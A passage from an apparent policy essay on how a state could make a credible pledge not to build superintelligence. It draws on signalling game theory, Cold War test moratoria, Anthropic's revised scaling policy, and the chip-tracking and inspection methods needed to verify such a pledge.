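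Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November and said their companies had slowed their own work, but this did not persuade the senior Chinese experts who met in Hong Kong two days later. In *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Kanchwala (2026) quotes Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, as saying "Development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace.

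But Gao was willing to restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those traits resemble the precursors that the Sanders-Casar bill lists. A state that wants Chinese support may therefore do better to propose a ban on a few dangerous kinds of system than to ask for slower progress in general, which people like Gao hear as a request to stay behind.

### Why a promise alone proves little

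Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can convey more information when the speaker and listener have closer interests. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can believe each other's hand signals, because neither wants a crash.

A simple example shows why a promise not to build superintelligence is harder to believe. Suppose Estmark and Corvania each choose between restraint and racing. Estmark values the outcomes as follows, and Corvania's values are the same with the names swapped.

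| | Corvania restrains | Corvania races |
|---|---|---|
| Estmark restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Estmark races | 3 | 2 |

The best result is for both countries to hold back. Racing alone is worse because Estmark might lose control of what it builds. But Estmark wants Corvania to hold back whatever Estmark plans to do, since Corvania's restraint raises Estmark's result from 0 to 4 if Estmark holds back and from 2 to 3 if it races. Estmark would therefore promise restraint whether or not it planned to keep the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about a game with the same structure in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990).

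Suppose Corvania believes that Estmark will hold back with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p to Corvania on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3.

Now suppose Corvania starts with only 30% trust and Estmark makes a bare pledge. Corvania thinks 90% of sincere states and 70% of insincere ones would make such a pledge. Out of 100 states like Estmark, 30 would be sincere, and 27 of those would pledge. Of the 70 insincere states, 49 would pledge too. Only 27 of the 76 pledging states are sincere, so Corvania's trust rises to 36%, far below what it needs.

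Estmark could instead take a step that most insincere states would consider too great a sacrifice. Suppose 90% of sincere states would take it but only 10% of insincere ones. Then 27 of the 30 sincere states and 7 of the 70 insincere ones take it. If Estmark does so, Corvania's confidence that it is sincere rises to 79%, and Corvania should restrain itself.

| What Estmark does | Sincere states that would do it | Insincere states that would do it | Corvania's trust afterwards |
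|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to pledge | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Makes a bare pledge | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| Takes a costly step | 90% | 10% | 79% |

A bare pledge is still better than silence, which would reduce Corvania's trust to 12.5%. But to raise Corvania's trust to two-thirds in a single step, Estmark needs to do something that fewer than about one in five insincere states would do.

### When trust is not enough

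All this assumes that Corvania would rather hold back together with Estmark than race alone. If racing alone were worth 3.5 instead of 3, Corvania would need 80% trust before it held back, and at 4 it would need certainty. At 5, no level of trust would be enough, because racing would be better whatever Estmark did.

The value a state places on racing alone depends mostly on how likely it thinks it is to keep control of a superintelligence. Suppose being the only country with one is worth 10 if people control it and 0 if they don't. A government that sees a 30% chance of control values racing alone at 3 and can be reassured, but one that sees a 50% chance values it at 5 and can't be reassured.

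Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that the value of racing alone is high. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts argue that even the winner could not escape the risks, which suggests that the value is low. If each government believed the other side's public statements, Washington would have more reason to trust Beijing than Beijing would have to trust Washington. But an insincere government would also encourage its experts to play down the value of winning.

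A state that wants a rival to hold back may therefore need to convince it that the danger is real, as well as that the pledge is sincere. Evidence that people can't yet control advanced AI could be more persuasive than another promise, especially if the rival's own scientists produced it.

### What makes a step convincing

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make its intentions believable. It sinks costs when it spends money it can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising an army. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for abandoning.

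Fearon found that leaders making threats of war do better on average by tying their hands. That may not be true of a superintelligence pledge. A government that expects to possess a controllable superintelligence may also expect to win the next election, ignore sanctions and defeat its enemies, so punishment after a breach would hardly deter it.

Sinking costs can also fail to prove sincerity. In the example, a sincere Estmark gains 2 by reassuring Corvania, because the outcome improves from 2 (both race) to 4 (both restrain). An insincere Estmark that values racing alone at 5 gains 3 by deceiving Corvania. If Estmark tried to prove its sincerity by destroying something worth 2.5, a sincere government would end up worse off and an insincere one would still profit. The step therefore has to hurt an insincere government more than a sincere one. Opening a data centre to foreign visitors might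 do this, because the visitors would be a nuisance to a sincere government but could ruin an insincere one's secret project.

Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to the Cold War in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). For Kydd, trusting a state means believing that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. He argued that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev changed Western minds with gestures that an expansionist government would have found too dangerous. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, which a government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep.

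Few leaders will take a step like that while they distrust the other side. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a state begin with a series of small conciliatory steps. It announces them, carries out each one on schedule and invites the other side to reciprocate in its own way. It continues for a while even if the other side doesn't reciprocate, but keeps enough strength to defend itself. If the other side does, the next steps can be larger.

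In June 1963, President Kennedy similarly announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The United States gave up fairly little by making the announcement, because it had finished a large series of tests the year before and could continue testing underground.

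Several smaller steps can together build trust. Suppose that 90% of sincere states and 50% of insincere ones would take each of Estmark's steps. Corvania's confidence that Estmark is sincere would rise from 30% to 44% after the first step, 58% after the second and 71% after the third. This assumes that an insincere state decides separately whether to take each step. If it has already planned to fake all three, Corvania learns nothing new from the second and third, so each step should be harder to fake than the last.

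*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds a warning about what to reveal. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

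When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the world has a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance doubles to 60%. Gestures that made rivals less afraid of each other's success would therefore help even if the race continued.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners. A pledging state should therefore try to show what it has stopped doing without revealing how good its best models are. For example, inspectors could report only whether a project had crossed the limit.

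### The Soviet test moratorium

In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The moratorium would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of tests and did not need to test for a while, and that nobody could reliably verify a complete ban.

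American officials who doubted the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests had a good argument for its first five months, because a state that has just finished its tests loses little by stopping. But Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In July 1986 he also let American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake-measuring instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. By then the Soviet Union had given up a lot of weapons research and some of its secrecy, which was much stronger evidence of sincerity than the first five months had provided, but Washington's policy did not change. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months.

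More evidence of Gorbachev's honesty would probably not have helped, because the American administration wanted to keep testing whatever the Soviet Union did. It said the United States needed tests as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and the administration was also developing new ones. In terms of the example, Washington valued racing more than mutual restraint.

The Soviet moratorium still had some effect. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop most American tests for a year, although the measure did not become law. The Soviet Union tested for the last time in October 1990, and the United States began its own moratorium in 1992. A sacrifice like this can influence legislators and later governments even when it fails to persuade the president in office, but a superintelligence pledge might not have seven years to do so.

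### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for a treaty or ask the Soviet Union for anything in return. The Army destroyed its stockpile over the next few years and turned part of its main research centre into a cancer laboratory.

Soon after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work better.

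Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was sincere, and destroying them was a real sacrifice. But his advisers thought they were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, so Soviet officials could suspect that he was giving up something he didn't need. The United States may even have undermined its own pledge. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had fed the Soviet Union false reports of a continuing secret weapons programme.

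Some Soviet leaders may also have believed Nixon and seen a chance to be the only country with such weapons. Although restraint reassures a state that fears falling behind, a state that wants to get ahead will be tempted to exploit it. The Americans survived being deceived because they still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that gave up superintelligence would have no comparable protection if its rival secretly built and managed to control one, so it has a strong reason to begin with steps it can reverse.

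### Steps that would be hard to fake

The following steps would give a rival evidence of very different strength. Estmark has the eight-month lead in this table.

| Step | Cost to a sincere state | Cost to a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pledge in speeches | None | None |
| Publish methods for controlling AI | Some commercial advantage | About the same |
| Deposit $50 billion abroad and lose it after a proven breach | Little | Little, if it expects to escape detection or earn trillions |
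| Stop the largest training run for 90 days with foreign observers present | Idle chips and late products | The same, plus more than a third of its lead |
| Reward and protect employees who report forbidden work | Some false alarms | Any engineer on a secret project could expose it |
| Move most advanced chips to data centres that foreign inspectors can enter | Lost privacy and some risk to trade secrets | Most of the hardware it needs for a secret project |
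| Let the rival buy more advanced chips while both keep the limits | Part of its commercial lead | The lead it hoped to freeze |

Giving up money is a weak signal of sincerity in AI. If Estmark's largest cluster has 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, leaving them idle for 90 days costs about $430 million. That is a large sum for a small country but trivial beside Anthropic's computing contracts. The lost time would hurt a cheating country much more than the lost money, provided observers confirmed that it had not moved the training to another building.

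The best way to reassure a rival depends on what the rival suspects. A leader has to show that it isn't trying to freeze its lead, so it should give up some of the advantage that lead provides. Estmark, as the leader, could sell Corvania more chips, but it would have to do so gradually because the sales could be disastrous if Corvania were the one cheating. A follower that needs to show it isn't secretly catching up could stop recruiting the leader's researchers and stop training its models on the answers of the leader's models, which would deprive it of its quickest way forward if it were stalling.

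Amodei's recent announcement shows how hard it is to send a convincing signal. On 30 November he revealed that Anthropic had delayed training a new model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), the company postponed the start from November to January, by at least six weeks, to protect its models against theft, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed down, "at a real competitive cost".

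A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in an industry where the leaders are months apart, and it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay alone. But a company that cared only about winning might also stop to fix 18,000 security problems, and better protection against theft helps Anthropic keep its lead over Chinese competitors. Amodei also announced the delay himself, after it had begun. Beijing would have had more reason to take notice if Anthropic had named a date in advance and let a Chinese scientist confirm that the chips were idle.

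Governments could begin with steps smaller than a halt. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy suggests that China and the United States expand expert dialogues, communicate better about major AI incidents and discuss safety testing. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, and Sheehan thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side to restraint. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it was too early to treat AI as an arms control problem, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

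A government that planned to break its pledge would give up almost nothing by taking part in these exchanges, so taking part can't show that it is sincere about superintelligence. The exchanges could still help by bringing the two countries' estimates of the danger closer together. They would also give officials practice at keeping small promises, though Kanchwala reported in December that the status of the dialogue and incident channel agreed in Washington was unclear.

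Anthropic has set a high standard for a full halt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that several leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to verify that the others "have actually stopped". If every state waited for this before doing anything, none would ever produce the evidence that the others need. Osgood's method offers a way to start. Estmark could announce:

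> On 1 March, Estmark will stop its largest training run for 90 days. Corvania may choose ten observers, who will have access to the whole data centre. We ask for nothing in advance. If Corvania takes a similar step by 30 May, we will extend the halt and move half of our advanced chips to data centres that its inspectors can enter. If it does not, we may resume training within the limits of our pledge, which remains in force.

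If Corvania ignored the offer, Estmark would lose three months of its eight-month lead. If Corvania responded, Estmark would next let it monitor half of Estmark's advanced chips, a step that would be much more damaging to a country that planned to cheat.

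## Checking that the pledge is kept, and what happens when it weakens

If Corvania accepted Estmark's offer, Corvania's inspectors could count the chips in Estmark's data centres and watch how engineers used them. They could still miss buildings that Estmark had not shown them, and research that needs hardly any chips. Outsiders have a good chance of detecting a very large secret training run, but they are much less likely to detect a small one and could easily miss a new idea.

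### How many chips a cheat would need

Suppose an AI chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, needs only about 290 chips for the same period.

| Size of the training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Price of the chips | Electricity for the chips |
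|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million | 20 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $90 million | 2 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $9 million | 200 kilowatts |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | $90,000 | 2 kilowatts |

The prices follow from the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s. According to Scher and colleagues, each chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 such chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A lower limit on training is safer but much harder to enforce. A developer breaking a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would have to hide as much electricity use as a town's. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it would only have to hide about 36 servers with eight chips each, which would fit in one large room.

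A violator willing to wait could use even fewer chips. At the speed assumed here, the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored facilities would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and chips running at 50% of their top speed.

Estmark could still put the lower limit into law. It should just not tell Corvania that inspectors can rule out every breach.

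### What outsiders can see

Sales are the easiest place to start, because so few companies make advanced chips. Investigators can compare the sales records of chipmakers and server companies with the chips that each owner declares. Smuggling weakens this method. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Even 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

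Satellites can find a large data centre by its size, its waste heat and the power lines leading to it. A government might disguise one as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all the smelters. Satellites are of little use for finding a room with 290 chips. For clusters that small, investigators would have to rely on sales records, informers in the black market, inspections and whistleblowers.

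Finding all the chip clusters would take time. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest clusters would take two years, although the text of the agreement gives governments only 120 days to declare all clusters.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a model usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. They could also install tamper-proof cameras and measure power use. Or they could have the operator declare what each chip has been working on, then repeat a sample of that work to see whether the results match. Under the draft, if inspectors can't tell whether the work is permitted, the operator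 has to switch the chips off.

Features built into the chips might eventually let inspectors do this remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a government trying to cheat in secret. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues are cautiously optimistic in an independent study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely separate layers of checks. Some use security features in chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheating government would have to defeat several layers at once, but nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices.

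The draft also allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The country concerned has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But every member of the agreement's executive council has to approve the inspection, and the first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites. The draft permits this surveillance and forbids members to obstruct it.

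Whistleblowers could expose a project of any size. Members of the agreement would have to protect them and their families from retaliation, offer them asylum and treat as void any secrecy contract that forbids such reports. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but noted that other countries might see this as bribing citizens to betray their own country.

### What they can hardly see

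Satellite photographs cannot reveal that an engineer has thought of a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. This may be feasible, since they estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. But a handful of people developing a completely different kind of AI on ordinary computers could escape all these checks.

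Checking how existing models are used may be an even bigger gap. A permitted data centre might run 10,000 copies of a model to answer customers' questions or to look for better training methods. The chips, cables and electricity bill could look much the same in both cases. To tell the difference, inspectors would probably have to read some of what the models write, which would expose customers' secrets as well as the company's.

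In 2025 Scher and colleagues did not consider controls on running models urgent, because models didn't seem capable enough to advance AI research much. They warned that governments would need more invasive controls once AI could substantially automate its own development. Since AI systems already do some of Anthropic's research, an agreement signed today would need at least some of those controls. Automation also makes whistleblowers less useful, because a project run mostly by AI has fewer employees who could report it.

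### What one state could offer without a treaty

Estmark can make itself easier to check without waiting for Corvania. MIRI suggests that before any treaty, governments could track the chips in their own countries, disclose what their most important AI systems can do and announce major training runs in advance. Estmark could do all of this alone, and it could also publish the location and capacity of every large data centre, promise not to build secret ones, and protect whistleblowers by law, including foreigners who report a project in another country. It could go further and let a foreign team repeat declared work at one data centre as a trial, which would help everyone find out whether the method works.

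These measures would show a good deal about Estmark's declared chips but much less about what it might be hiding, so Corvania would still need its own intelligence to look for undeclared chips. Estmark also can't make Corvania adopt the same measures, and it can't get complete sales records from foreign chipmakers.

### Leaving the agreement, or never joining it

The MIRI draft has no end date, but a member may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, the member must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

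Without that second requirement, the notice could make things worse. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete 12 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, one after another, before its year was up. But it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up all its AI chips because it had decided to leave, especially if it was leaving to use them. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each country could permanently switch off the other's chips, but generals in both countries would probably strongly oppose it.

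Countries that never join would have trouble buying chips, because members would normally refuse to sell them any. If there were credible evidence that any country, including a member or one that had left, was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the project. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this threat openly makes it more effective. The threat may deter a small country, but attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to help prevent.

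A pledge by one state has none of these mechanisms, so whether it lasts depends on the government that made it. Two earlier promises show how such a pledge can fail.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States and Britain were about to carry out theirs. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and designed a network of monitoring stations that they thought could detect all but fairly small explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union had resumed testing by then and carried out two more tests in the first days of November, but after that all three countries stopped.

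The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held back from nuclear testing for almost three years without a treaty, and nobody ever built the full monitoring network. The American commitment ran out earlier, at the end of 1959, when Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. In February 1960 France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara.

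In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected in a note, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August, blaming Western threats and the French tests, and began testing two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing in mid-September.

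President Kennedy said the following March that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. He complained of secret preparations and said that top scientists could not be expected to keep preparing for experiments that might never happen. A state that means to keep a superintelligence pledge has the same disadvantage, because its best engineers will find other work while a state that plans to break the pledge can keep its team together.

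Other countries easily detected the Soviet explosions, but they had missed the preparations. Missing them was tolerable for nuclear tests because countries still had time to respond after the first explosion. They might not have time to respond after a superintelligence is built, so inspectors would have to find the preparations.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it didn't have those safeguards in time. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

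Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but this proved little, and more powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Governments had also done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. Some safeguards it would eventually need, such as protection against the best-equipped foreign spies, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

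Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. The other is when every competitor near the front has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

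Anthropic also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and kept its existing safeguards. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Chris Painter of METR, who thought the change to the pledge showed that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode with its safety plans".

Critics were angry because they had taken the promise literally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company had broken promises people relied on and had made future cooperation between laboratories and governments harder. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

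Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't follow similar rules. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. In the comments, one critic answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change its commitment whenever it likes.

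Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were also unhappy at first that the company had dropped the commitment. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also argue that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause. Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to abandon the promise openly than to break it quietly later.

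Both sides have a point, since Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy but used that right before the situation it feared had arisen. This also makes the case worrying for a national pledge, because a government could give almost all of the company's reasons. It could say that the evidence is unclear, that rivals won't stop, and that a careful country does more good by staying at the front. If those reasons are enough to end the pledge, it will last only until keeping it requires a real sacrifice.

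Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The training delay Anthropic announced in November is slight evidence in the company's favour.

### Signs that a pledge is weakening

A government rarely announces that it is losing interest in a promise. Outsiders can often see it in the details first.

One sign that a pledge is weakening is a change in what its words mean. Anthropic's old policy required the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher there. Williams and Freund found that the new policy has only a higher threshold, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and no longer commits the company to making that case. Something similar happened during the nuclear test moratorium. American scientists at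 Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments with nuclear material that released so little nuclear energy that the government didn't count them as tests. The experiments were meant to make weapons safer, but Soviet officials would have been unlikely to believe that without proof.

Exceptions for defence also tend to grow. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless "bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Under the second version of the rules, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. A state might at first exempt only research on defence against a rival's superintelligence, but a few years later its army might be building one.

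Neither case involved an independent judge who could be replaced. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust the company set up. If a state has an independent panel, outsiders should watch its appointments and budget. It would be a bad sign if Estmark's government replaced two sceptical members a month before the panel was due to judge the national laboratory's system.

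A weakening pledge is easiest to miss when its renewal date passes without a renewal. After 1959 the United States still wasn't testing nuclear weapons, so little seemed to have changed, but it was no longer under any promise not to test.

None of this proves that a state is planning to cheat, since definitions and training limits do go out of date. Outsiders should ask whether the changes loosen the rules, whether they come just before a large training run, and whether the government has explained them. It helps if outsiders can see each change. For example, Anthropic had issued three more versions of its policy by the end of May, each with a marked-up copy.

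### Making a pledge harder to abandon

The most obvious remedy is to make the pledge law. Anthropic's board could rewrite the company's policy, and Khrushchev could end the Soviet moratorium without a public debate. If Estmark's pledge were a law, a court could stop a laboratory from breaking it until parliament repealed it. The government would have to persuade parliament to do that, though a frightened parliament might agree in a day.

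Fixed review dates keep a pledge from being forgotten. The MIRI draft calls for a conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues think the interval may need to be shorter. Given the pace of AI development in 2026, a yearly review seems more sensible. The pledge should stay in force even if a review doesn't take place.

A notice period gives other countries time to respond. In 1961 they had two days. A year would be much better, as long as the government couldn't use it to train the forbidden system. Estmark could add:

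> The government will ask parliament to make this pledge law and will report on it every year. The pledge remains in force even if a report is late. The government will publish any change to a definition, a limit or the membership of a judging body 90 days before the change takes effect. Estmark may withdraw only after a vote in parliament and 12 months' public notice. During those 12 months, its largest data centres will stand idle, with foreign inspectors present.

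A determined government could ignore the pledge entirely, but it would probably have to expel the inspectors first, and Corvania would know about that the same day.
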